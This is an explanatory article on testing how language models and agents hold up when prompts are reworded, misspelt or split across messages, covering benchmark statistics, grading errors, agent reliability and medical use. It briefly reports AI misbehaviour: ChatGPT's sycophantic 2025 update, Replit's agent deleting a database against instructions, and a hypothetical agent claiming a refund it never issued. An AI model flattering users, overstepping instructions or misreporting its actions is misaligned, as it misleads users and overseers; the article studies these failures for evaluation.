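The left side is the total variance. The average of (a − A)² is the item part, which is large if the model does much better on some items than on others. The average of a(1 − a) is the prompt part. An item adds nothing to it if the model is always right or always wrong, and adds the most if the model is right half the time.

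Take four invented items with five versions each, on which the model gets 5, 5, 3 and 0 versions right:

| Item | Accuracy a | a(1 − a) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

The overall accuracy is 13/20, or 0.65, so the total variance is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275. The prompt part is 0.24/4 = 0.06, which leaves 0.1675 for the item part. The brittleness score is 0.06/0.2275, or 26%. To score a model on several benchmarks, Romanou and colleagues divide the sum of the prompt parts by the sum of the total variances.

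The brittleness score, which is the prompt part's share of total variance, can mislead when accuracy is very high. Suppose a model always gets 96 of 100 items right and gets the other four right half the time. Its accuracy is 98%, so its total variance is 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196. The prompt part is 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01, which gives a brittleness score of 51%. Another model always gets 50 items right, always gets 40 wrong and gets the remaining ten right half the time. It has more than twice as many unstable items, but its score is only 10% because its total variance is much larger. The prompt part itself ranks the two models correctly, at 0.01 for the first and 0.025 for the second.

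With a single run per version, the prompt part also includes randomness. Repeated runs can separate it out. Let r be the model's accuracy over many runs of one version of an item. The within-item variance then splits again:

a(1 − a) = variance of r between versions + average of r(1 − r)

Only the variance between versions is due to the wording. The average of r(1 − r) is run-to-run randomness. Romanou and colleagues derive the same three-way split but assume the randomness is negligible because their models generate text almost deterministically. That assumption is harder to check for models they could access only through a company's servers.

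### What to report

Miller and Wang both want benchmark results to come with better-defined error bars. Their advice, together with the problems above, suggests a minimum list for a robustness test:

- The number of items, and the number of independent groups if several items share a text or a template.
- Accuracy before and after each edit, with the number of answers that broke and the number that recovered.
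- The accuracy drop, with its paired standard error or 95% interval.
- The number of runs per prompt, the temperature, and the flip rate when the prompts stay the same.
- Every edit tried, with its settings and result, even if the headline is the largest drop.
- The number of versions behind any worst-case or consistency score, and the same score for an equal number of unchanged reruns.
- Both parts of the variance as well as the share, if the report includes a brittleness score.
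- The exact model version and the grader, since a grader that rejects correct answers in an unexpected format can look like a brittle model.

Wang also recommends that people who run leaderboards publish the result for every question, ideally from several runs. Anyone can then calculate a paired interval for two models without paying to run either again.

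## How far current language models depend on wording and format

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar and colleagues (2023) provided some of the first evidence that a prompt's formatting can change a model's score. They changed only formatting, such as capitals, spaces and the separators between parts of a prompt. According to Romanou and colleagues, these changes significantly affected performance. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, cite swings of up to 76 points from formatting alone.

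The order of the options in a multiple-choice question also affects a model's score. Kodavali and Singh describe work by Zheng and colleagues (2023), *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, which traced part of this effect to a preference for certain option letters. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly regardless of the order and picks A on the other 30. It scores 100% if the right answer is always A, but 70% if it is always C. If the right answers are spread evenly over four letters, the model scores about 78%, and that score alone doesn't reveal the preference.

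Models have changed a great deal since 2023, so these results show what can go wrong but not how often it still does.

### Fifteen edits and eight models

In the October 2026 revision of Brittlebench, Romanou and colleagues report results for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open models from the Llama and Qwen families. All eight models answered questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and GPQA. Two of the open models also wrote code for HumanEval and solved GSM8K's maths problems. The 15 edits fall into four groups, and nearly all of them left the correct answer unchanged in the validity check described earlier:

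- Word-level edits misspell, delete, split or merge words, or insert extra spaces.
- Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks before and after the text.
- Added text gives the model a persona, makes an emotional appeal or explains the question in other words.
- Paraphrases, which GPT-4o wrote, change the vocabulary, the sentence structure or both.

The table shows each model's original accuracy and how much that accuracy drops under the most damaging edit in each group. The figures are averages over the six multiple-choice benchmarks, without worked examples in the prompt.

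| Model | Original accuracy (%) | Word-level edits | Padding | Added text | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7 | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
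| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Word-level edits hurt every model by a similar amount. The most harmful edit for Claude Opus 4.5 was inserting runs of up to ten spaces at random, often in the middle of words, which people rarely do by accident. Typing errors in about half the words lowered its score by 4.3 points, and extra spaces around punctuation lowered it by 0.2. As Romanou and colleagues increased the number of typing errors for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B, accuracy fell fairly steadily.

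The effects of padding varied much more. Putting quotation marks around the text lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 21.6 points, the largest drop in the table. The same edit lowered Qwen3 8B's score by 27.3 points when the prompt included worked examples. Padding Claude's prompts with spaces raised its score by 1.5 points, so differences of about that size may mean little.

Most models handled paraphrases well, and the two Llama 3.1 models scored two to three points higher on them than on the original questions. Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o, which wrote the paraphrases, may have made the questions easier by standardising the language. Clumsy rewording by people could lower scores more.

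GPT-5 lost between 3.5 and 5.7 points under ten very different edits, from split words to paraphrases, but almost nothing under padding. Because the ten losses were so similar, they may have a common cause, such as a difference between the runs with those edits and the original run. Repeating the runs could have tested this, but each prompt was run only once. The researchers also set GPT-5 to minimal reasoning, so they treat its results as a lower limit on what it can do.

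In one case study, some combinations of two edits, applied one after the other to MMLU questions, lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy by about 45 points. The order of the edits also mattered. The study tested only this model, which was unusually sensitive to quotation marks, so other models may lose less accuracy.

Both commercial models date from 2025, and newer ones are now in use. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested some of these, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K3, but only as graders.

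### How much the rankings changed

Romanou and colleagues ranked the six open models on each benchmark before and after every edit. The order changed in 63% of cases.

That figure counts any change in ranking, including a swap between two models with almost the same score. For six models, one swap between neighbours leaves a rank correlation of 0.94. Without worked examples, the average correlation was 0.63 after padding with line breaks and 0.67 with quotation marks, which suggests larger changes. It was 0.91 after adding extra spaces around punctuation, although that edit changed no open model's average accuracy by more than 1.1 points.

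Some of the 63% therefore probably comes from near-ties and random variation. The exact order of similar models is unreliable, but the figure isn't evidence that most edits turn a strong model into a weak one. This comparison did not include the commercial models.

### Reasoning before answering

Step-by-step reasoning may help a model work out what a damaged question means. To test this, Romanou and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 with and without it on original questions and on questions with typing errors, deleted stopwords or extra spaces.

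Accuracy fell from 93.02% to 90.64% with reasoning, a drop of 2.38 points, and from 92.00% to 89.21% without it, a drop of 2.79 points. Reasoning raised accuracy on both kinds of question but reduced the drop by only about a seventh.

The researchers also asked GPT-5 to rate the written reasoning from 0 to 100. Its ratings were two to three points lower for edited questions, and reasoning that led to correct answers tended to get higher ratings. Romanou and colleagues infer that reasoning helps mainly when the edit hasn't damaged it. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker because GPT-5 saw the correct answer when it rated the reasoning, and may have given higher ratings to reasoning that pointed towards that answer.

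### Right answers that a grader rejects

Hua and colleagues argue that many reported failures are grading errors. Suppose the invented shop's chat model correctly classifies 90% of reviews under each of two instructions. When told "Reply with one word", it does. When asked "What does the customer think?", it replies to 40% of the reviews with a sentence such as "The customer is pleased with the kettle."

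A grader that accepts only "positive" or "negative" rejects every reply written as a sentence. If the model is equally accurate in both forms of reply, its score under the second instruction is 0.90 × 0.60, or 54%. The shop would see a drop of 36 points even though the model classified the reviews just as accurately.

Multiple-choice tests can have a similar problem even when the model doesn't write an answer. In log-likelihood scoring, a program compares the probabilities the model assigns to each option as the next piece of text and counts the most probable option as the model's choice. If the instruction makes the model likely to begin with "The best answer is", every option letter has a low probability as the next word, and the most probable letter may not be the answer the model would have given.

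Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks. Four were open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the others were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-4o wrote 12 prompt templates for each benchmark, which varied the instructions and the required answer format but not the questions. The researchers then compared the usual rule-based scores with scores from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which graded each reply using the question and the correct answer.

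On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under log-likelihood scoring, depending on the template. The standard deviation across templates was 28 percentage points with this method, but only half a point when a model graded the answers.

The rankings also became more stable. These are the average rank correlations between templates for the four open models:

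| Benchmark | Log-likelihood scoring | Model grader |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

An ordinary program can also be a good grader. For MATH, a set of mathematics problems, Hua and colleagues used a program that simplifies expressions and checks whether two are equal. The rankings were as stable with this program as with the model grader, with a correlation of 0.96 in both cases.

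### Steady averages, changing answers

For each benchmark, the researchers also had people grade one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. Their grades closely matched the model grader's, which supports its use for this task.

For 73% of the questions, the verdict was the same under every template. The share ranged from 88% on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, to 52% on GPQA Diamond. Hua and colleagues take this as evidence that the template has minimal effect on correctness, but the model answered the other 27% of the questions correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others.

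The averages can stay steady because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Requiring the same verdict 12 times is a strict test. But the models always chose their most probable next word, which removes most of the usual randomness, so the templates probably caused many of the changes. Someone who asks GPQA-style questions in their own words has less reason for confidence than someone who only compares averages.

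### Graders depend on wording too

When a model grader replaces a rule, its verdict may depend on how its own instructions are worded. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested 25 models as graders on 880 items, using differently worded instructions. One asked whether a statement was "factually correct", and another whether it was "accurate".

Each grader judged each item twice with one instruction and twice with another. The researchers measured how often its verdicts matched across the two wordings and subtracted how often they matched when the wording stayed the same. The difference estimates the effect of wording beyond the normal variation between repeated runs. For the main results, they excluded graders whose verdicts matched less than 90% of the time under the same wording, because agreement that low leaves less room for a change in wording to reduce it.

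| Grading task | Average loss of agreement from rewording |
|---|---|
| Rate the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Decide whether a statement is correct | 5.7 points |
| Choose the better of two replies | 4.5 points |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | 3.4 points |

Models from the same company may share weaknesses, so Bellibatlu and colleagues didn't count them as independent evidence. After this adjustment, only the first two losses were clearly above the 2-point threshold the researchers had set for a meaningful effect.

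Newer models were also affected. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 18.0 points of agreement on coherence and 3.0 on factual correctness, and Kimi K3 lost 7.2 and 4.4. The researchers did not get an independent check that each pair of instructions asked for the same judgement. If two instructions imply slightly different standards of coherence, a grader is right to give different ratings.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), a much smaller study, used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini to choose the better of two replies to each of ten questions. Each model judged each question 20 times with each of two wordings of the instruction. Changing the wording changed the majority verdict in 5 of the 20 combinations of model and question.

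Some of those changes may be due to chance, because the replies were close in quality, with average ratings of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. In the study's main experiment, a majority of 20 votes matched the majority of 50 about 97% of the time, so chance would probably explain one or two of the five changes. Five out of 20 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 49%.

These findings don't overturn those of Hua and colleagues, whose grader had the correct answer to compare with, whereas the graders in the other two studies had to judge correctness or quality on their own. Hua and colleagues also gave the grader the same instructions for all 12 templates of a test, so its sensitivity to those instructions can't explain the differences between templates.

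The choice of grader can still affect the result. Hua and colleagues repeated the ARC-Challenge test with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and got nearly the same scores for six of the seven models. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, though, the standard deviation across templates was 0.5 points with GPT-4o-mini grading and 2.0 points when Gemini graded its own answers. Laboratories that use different graders or grading instructions could therefore disagree about how robust the same model is.

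### Did Brittlebench reject right answers?

For its multiple-choice questions, Brittlebench let each model reason freely but told it to put its final choice inside a special answer tag. A program then extracted the option from the tag and ignored everything else. A model that worked out the right answer but ended with "so it must be B", without the tag, would get no credit.

The score is therefore a product:

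score = share of answers the program can read × accuracy on those answers

Suppose the program can read 99% of the model's answers to the shop's original reviews and 95% of its answers to misspelt ones, while accuracy on the readable answers falls from 92% to 90%. The score drops 5.6 points, from 91.1% to 85.5%. Less than half of that drop comes from the model making more mistakes on the answers the program can read.

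Some of Brittlebench's largest drops look like failures of this kind. With worked examples and quotation marks in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7%, far below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. If at least 20% of the answers the program could read were correct, it read at most 53% of all the answers. The quotation marks or the worked examples may have led the model to leave out the tag.

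The models' answers to the GSM8K problems are also worth checking. Llama 3.3 70B scored only 54% on the original problems, whereas Gemma 2 27B, a smaller and older model, got 92% of a sample right in the GSM-Symbolic study. Adding text to the prompt raised Llama's score to 66%, and padding lowered Qwen3 32B's from 65% to 20%. Romanou and colleagues attribute Qwen's drop to unstable reasoning, but a grader that misses correct answers in an unexpected format could also cause it.

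The objection is weaker for word-level edits, which change the question but leave the instruction about the answer tag intact. The reasoning experiment also partly addresses it by excluding questions where the program couldn't extract an answer. Claude Opus 4.5 still lost 2.79 points without reasoning and 2.38 with it.

In the main results, the same three edits lowered Claude's score by an average of 5.1 points. Unreadable answers may explain part of the difference, but the main results also weight all six benchmarks equally, while the reasoning experiment gives more weight to those with more questions. Some of Claude's loss is therefore real, though it may be closer to three points than to five.

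### Does robustness come with accuracy?

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues propose that models become robust on a task once they master it. Across the 54 combinations of their nine open models and six datasets, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in strict consistency, the share of questions a model answered the same way under all 24 settings. Consistency was about 10.5 points higher for every 10 points of accuracy.

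They conclude that researchers may not need to put as much effort into measuring robustness separately, because it is likely to improve as accuracy does. They add that models may already be reliable enough to use on older, easier tasks.

The two measures aren't fully independent, because both come from the same answers. If a model gives different answers to two versions of a question, at least one must be wrong. With 24 versions, every inconsistent question therefore costs at least 1/24 of a question in accuracy:

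consistency ≥ 1 − 24 × (1 − accuracy)

At 97% accuracy, consistency can't be lower than 28%. The minimum rises to 76% at 99% accuracy and 100% at 100% accuracy, so near the top of the scale, arithmetic alone makes consistency high when accuracy is high. Below about 96% accuracy, the formula sets no minimum, and a model could give the same wrong answer every time. Consistency still falls with accuracy in that range, which is an empirical finding that the formula doesn't explain.

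However, grading errors could make the link between accuracy and consistency look stronger than it is. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues told the models to give only the final answer and counted it as correct only if it matched the expected text exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces. A model that sometimes wrote "The answer is B" instead of "B" would look less accurate and less consistent than it was.

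The 92.4% also depends heavily on the choice of datasets. Average accuracy ranged from 97% on IMDb film reviews to 45% on GPQA, and differences between datasets account for about 87% of the variation in accuracy. The result is therefore mainly evidence that models are more consistent on easy datasets than on hard ones, and much weaker evidence that the more accurate of two models on the same dataset will also be more consistent.

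The two gpt-oss models have nearly equal accuracy on BoolQ, so the overall trend predicts a difference of about one point in consistency, but the difference is 22 points, as described earlier. On MMLU, their accuracy differs by 6 points and their consistency by 40%. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues mention these cases but consider differences between models modest compared with the overall trend. For someone choosing between these two models, though, the differences matter more than the trend.

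ToRR, an earlier benchmark of questions about tables, measures robustness differently. Across its ten datasets, average accuracy and robustness had a correlation of 0.91. But on one of them, FinQA, Llama 3.1 8B had the highest robustness score of the 14 models even though it was right only 4% of the time. Its scores hardly varied because it nearly always failed.

Brittlebench allows a rough comparison of models on typing errors and other damaged text, which the 24 settings mostly left out. Word-level changes lowered Qwen3 32B's accuracy by at most 7.5 points and Llama 3.1 8B's by at most 9.4, which are similar drops for models that started 38 points apart. But if guessing yields 25%, Qwen lost about 13% of its lead over guessing and Llama lost about half. By that measure, Qwen, the more accurate model, was much more robust, although unreadable answers may exaggerate Llama's loss.

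### Where the three studies agree

Much of the disagreement arises because the researchers changed different things. Hua and colleagues varied the instructions and left the questions unchanged, while Romanou and colleagues mostly changed the questions. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compared tasks of very different difficulty.

Their results are reasonably consistent. When a model is good at a task, rewording the instructions usually has little effect on its average score if the grader can recognise its answers. Heavy damage to the text still lowers the score of a strong model like Claude Opus 4.5 by a few points. Individual answers are less stable than averages, especially on hard questions. If a score suddenly drops 20 points after a change in format, some of the answers should be read before attributing the drop to the model.

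None of the three studies combined all the checks needed to separate these effects. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once and read the answers with a strict rule. Hua and colleagues didn't test misspelt questions, and Ashury-Tahan and colleagues relied on exact matching and tested no closed models. A better test would run the original prompts twice and the edited prompts once, save every answer, and grade each with both a rule and a model given the correct answer.

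The invented shop could do this for 1,000 reviews with 3,000 answers from its chat model. Suppose that, according to the rule, typing errors turn 60 right answers into wrong ones. If the model grader accepts 35 of them and a person who reads those 35 agrees, the shop should fix its answer format or its grading rule for those, and look for a weakness in the chat model only in the other 25.

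## Testing agents and systems in use

Suppose the invented shop lets its chat model answer customers directly. The shop gives the model instructions, passages that a search program finds in the returns policy, and tools for looking up orders and issuing refunds. Developers call a model that acts through tools an agent. Customers write several messages and often leave out information the agent needs, such as the order number.

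Testers can slice or transform each of these parts:

| Part of the system | A slice to measure | A transformation to try |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Conversations where two of the shop's rules apply | Reword a rule |
| Retrieved documents | Questions where the search missed the right passage | Add a passage about another product |
| Tools | Requests that need three or more tool calls | Return an error or change the date format |
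| Several turns | Conversations of more than five messages | Spread one request over several messages |
| Incomplete requests | First messages without an order number | Delete a detail, so that the agent should ask for it |

Testing agents also requires a different grader. An agent can write "I've refunded your kettle" without issuing a refund, so checking the order database is safer than checking the reply.

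### The same task, five times

An agent may take different steps each time it attempts a task, and one wrong step can spoil the rest. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure how often this changes the result. If p is the share of runs in which the agent completes a task, then

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent completes it in all five runs or fails it in all five. A task completed in four of the five runs scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36, and one completed in three scores 0.04. An agent that always completes the same six of ten tasks and always fails the other four has 60% accuracy and a consistency of 1. An agent that completes each of the ten tasks in three of five runs has the same accuracy, but its consistency is 0.04. The shop could send the four tasks that the first agent fails to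 its staff, but it can't tell in advance when the second agent will fail.

With only five runs, the measure is slightly too high on average. An agent with a 50% chance of succeeding on each run of every task should score 0, but it would average 0.2 because some tasks would come out 4–1 or 5–0 by chance.

A stricter measure applies worst-case accuracy to repeated runs, counting a task as solved only if the agent succeeds in every run. If an agent has a 90% chance of success in each run and the runs are independent, its chance of succeeding in all of five runs is 0.9⁵, or 59%.

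How much consistency an agent needs depends on whether someone checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a coding assistant can be useful if it is right 90% of the time, because a programmer reads its suggestions before using them. The same success rate may be unacceptable for an agent that issues refunds on its own.

### Faults, formats and paraphrases

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. The first was the GAIA validation set, 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files or running code. The second was the airline part of τ-bench, in which the agent serves a simulated customer and has to leave the booking database in the right state. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

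They ran each task five times, with the temperature at zero where the model allowed it, and then changed the conditions:

| Test | What they changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tool faults | Each tool call had a 20% chance of a fault, such as a timeout or a server error | Little harm to most models |
| Formats | Renamed fields, rewrote dates and times, and wrapped the tools' responses differently | Little harm to most models |
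| Paraphrases | GPT-4o rewrote each request five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations | Large differences between models, especially on GAIA |

The score for each test is 1 minus the relative drop in accuracy, capped at 1, so a fall from 80% to 76% scores 0.95.

The result for tool faults is weaker than it looks because few of the faults reach the agent. In the published procedure, the testing program retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30% chance of recovery on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. All three retries fail only 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so a fault reaches the agent in about 2% of its calls. Over ten calls, the chance that it encounters any fault is roughly one in five. The format changes were also fairly mild, and Rabanser and colleagues note that they left out bigger changes such as a reorganised database.

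They find it counterintuitive that agents cope with technical failures but do worse when tasks are reworded. Part of the explanation may be that the agents encountered so few technical failures. They also suggest that rewording has less effect on τ-bench because only a few actions are possible, while on GAIA a slightly different reading of the question can start the agent on a different web search. Bad paraphrases could also contribute. GAIA's grader requires nearly an exact match, so an agent would fail if GPT-4o dropped a detail about the form of the answer. The automatic filter removed only leftover formatting and very short texts.

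These results seem to contradict Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, who argue that robustness follows task difficulty. Rabanser and colleagues found no systematic link between robustness and GAIA's three difficulty levels, except on paraphrases, the only one of their three tests that resembles the rewording in the other study. The difficulty of a question may affect how sensitive an agent is to wording but may have little effect on its ability to handle a server error.

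### Did reliability lag behind accuracy?

Over the two years of releases, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks. Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Predictability measures how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Consistency also covers the agent's steps and costs. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

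The comparison with accuracy isn't quite fair, because tool faults and format changes make up two-ninths of the overall score and most models were already close to the maximum on both. That part of the score had almost no room to rise. The separate results for each measure are more informative. Outcome consistency stayed modest even for the newest models, which is a problem for anyone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised.

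After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. In recent Claude models, these ratings have become closer to actual success rates. But an agent that succeeds 70% of the time and always answers "70" doesn't help its user decide which results to check. On τ-bench, only Claude Opus 4.5's and 4.7's ratings helped separate failures from successes, and only modestly.

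The τ-bench figures are also imprecise because they come from only 26 tasks. At 80% accuracy, the 95% interval for a single run is about ±15 percentage points, and repeated runs remove only the part of this uncertainty that comes from randomness in the agent. Rabanser and colleagues used one agent program per benchmark, so a different program around the same model could give different results.

They also match their measures to well-known failures, such as when Replit's coding agent deleted a company's database despite instructions not to. They conclude that testing could have revealed each weakness before release. This is plausible, but they chose the measures already knowing about the failures, and they didn't test the systems involved.

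### One request over several messages

A paraphrased request still gives the agent all the information at once. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split requests across several messages. One of their maths problems asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the production rate, the target and the melting rate in later messages.

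The researchers split 600 requests from existing benchmarks into pieces. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per message, in its own words. As a control, they put all the pieces into a single message as a list. If a model does well on the list and badly in the conversation, the wording of the pieces can't be the cause. They ran 15 models ten times on each version, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations.

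These are GPT-4.1's average scores out of 100:

| Task | Original request | Pieces in one list | Pieces over several messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Tool calls | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| School maths | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all models and tasks, the relative drop in score from the original requests to the conversations averaged 39%. For GPT-4.1, it was 38%, or 27 points. Scores on the list averaged 95% of the original, so the rewording had little effect. The models did worse in conversation even though they could try several times and the conversation ended as soon as they gave a correct answer.

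Laban and colleagues report that models often guess at missing details, propose a full solution too early and then keep relying on it. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting the user's instructions across two messages was enough to lower performance. Repeating all the user's earlier messages in each new one recovered only 18% of GPT-4o's loss.

The researchers attribute most of the loss in performance from single messages to conversations to unreliability rather than ability. For each request, they define ability as the model's 90th-percentile score over ten runs, and unreliability as the gap between its 90th and 10th percentiles. In conversations, ability was 16% lower and unreliability 112% higher.

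Much of that split follows from the definitions. In four of the six tasks, each answer scores either 0 or 100, so a model that succeeds in two to eight of its ten runs gets 100 for both ability and unreliability. A fall from ten successes to three therefore counts entirely as unreliability. The drop in average scores isn't affected by these definitions.

Unlike most real users, the simulated user reveals only one fact at a time. But it always supplies all the facts eventually and never changes its mind, which makes its conversations easier than many real ones.

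### Newer models in conversation

Laban's team later retested models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the loss shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10–20% on Python tasks. The progress may be smaller than this suggests, because the article measures the loss in conversations against the single list, whereas the original 39% was measured against the full request. Against the list, the original loss would have been about 36%.

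*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran the same kind of test on five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, and found losses of about 14 to 22 points. Models that did better on the full request didn't necessarily hold up better in conversation.

The researchers also tested whether a model's own earlier replies mislead it. They took finished conversations, replaced every model reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. Scores rose by only 2.7 points on average. Replacing the replies removes useful work as well as bad guesses, so the average may hide larger effects in both directions. In 237 conversations that had gone badly, the researchers replaced one reply at a time, making about six attempts per conversation. At least one replacement helped in 64% of these conversations. Some of those gains could be luck, because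 each conversation had about six chances to improve.

Agents with tools show a similar pattern. *TurnFlow* (2026) reports that many tasks that agents consistently failed in conversation became solvable when the agents received all the facts in one message. In some failures, the agent noticed a capacity limit early but gradually gave in as the user asked for more.

*ToolTurns* (2026) tests a series of requests within one dialogue. Scores were 2 to 16 points lower on the second follow-up than on the opening request, and Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 74.7% to 68.6%. The judge model wasn't given the tool results from earlier requests, so it may have rejected correct answers that relied on them. GPT-OSS, one of the tested models, often wrote its answer as ordinary text instead of calling the tool that ends a task, which also lowered its score.

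When a system searches documents, splitting a question across several messages can also change what the search finds. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) separates this effect from the model's trouble with conversation, and reports that how well a search method performs on single questions doesn't predict how well it performs on split ones. The shop would therefore need to check which policy passages its search returns after "What about the other one?".

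### Patients' messages

Patients write with typos, leave things out and express worry in different ways, and such differences can affect a model's medical advice. In *The Medium Is the Message*, Gourabathina and colleagues (2025) changed non-clinical features of patients' messages, such as gender markers, spacing, typing errors and tone, and asked four models whether the patient should manage the problem at home, visit a clinic or receive further resources such as a test. After these changes, the models recommended self-management about 7–9% more often, which could lead someone who needs medical care to go without it.

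Changing the tone of a patient's message can also change its medical meaning. A patient who writes "my head is absolutely killing me" may be describing a worse headache than one who writes "I have a headache", so a doctor might reasonably respond differently. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) therefore collects answers to the same altered texts from both people and models. Llama 3 8B rewrote clinical texts to swap or remove the patient's gender or to make the tone more uncertain or more colourful, and two AI agents turned some texts into conversations between patient and doctor. Four models answered three yes/no treatment questions about each of 800 texts, three times each, for a total of 28,800 answers, and people gave another 7,200.

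*Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) uses clinicians as the baseline for five models, including GPT-4o and MedGemma. If clinicians change their advice after an edit to the input as often as the model does, the edit probably changed something medically relevant, but if only the model changes its advice, the model seems brittle.

Models also do worse on follow-up medical questions. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses 238 real exchanges that began with a patient's question. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the first question to 59.0 on the next, and Claude Haiku's fell from 72.3 to 51.9. The later questions may be harder, a possibility that the list in Laban's study rules out but this comparison does not. GPT-5's lead over GPT-4o shrank from 17 points on the first question to about nine on the later ones.

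### Good answers that don't reach the user

A system can fail even when its model can answer correctly. In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions drawn from a set of ten medical situations. Each person had to name a possible condition and decide what to do, such as call an ambulance or see a family doctor. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any source they liked.

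| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a model did no better than people without one. A model working alone received the whole description, while a person using one had to decide which symptoms to mention and which of its suggestions to believe. The models are from 2024, so newer ones might help more, but a higher score on medical exams wouldn't be enough to show that.

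Bean and colleagues also replaced the people with simulated patients and found that the simulations didn't predict where real people would fail. The same problem could affect every test in which a language model plays the user, including Laban's and τ-bench. Developers can easily run such tests often, but they still need to watch some real people use the system.

### A release that passed its tests

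On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them too readily, even when their doubts or anger called for a more careful reply. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) describes what OpenAI's checks had shown before the release.

The offline tests, run before release and without real users, generally looked good. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, which compares two versions on randomly chosen groups, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight. Its release process had no specific test for sycophancy.

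Adding more users to the A/B test might not have revealed the sycophancy, because the test measured users' approval and people often like being agreed with. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals, and thought this might have weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

### Sampling real conversations

Real traffic can reveal problems that nobody thought to test. If a shop's agent handles 20,000 conversations a month, staff could read 400 chosen at random. If they found errors in 5% of them, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate would be about 3% to 7%. But if only 2% of conversations involve refunds, where the agent's mistakes cost the most, the sample would include only about eight of them, too few to estimate the error rate for refunds with any precision.

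The shop can sample refunds separately and then weight the results by their share of traffic. Suppose staff find errors in 15% of 200 refund conversations and 4% of 200 others. The overall error rate is

0.02 × 15% + 0.98 × 4% = 4.2%

Complaints and thumbs-down ratings help find failures, but they can't be used to measure the error rate, because a customer who wrongly gets a refund, for example, seldom complains. Staff should remove names and addresses before anyone reuses customer conversations as test cases.

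The shop can also run invariance tests on logged conversations, with the refund tool disconnected so that nobody receives any money.

### Staged release and monitoring

In a staged release, a developer gives a new version to a small share of users and expands it if the results are good. The shop should assign customers at random to the old or new version and compare the two over the same days, because customers' questions change after a sale or a faulty batch of kettles. It should also decide in advance which results would make it go back to the old version.

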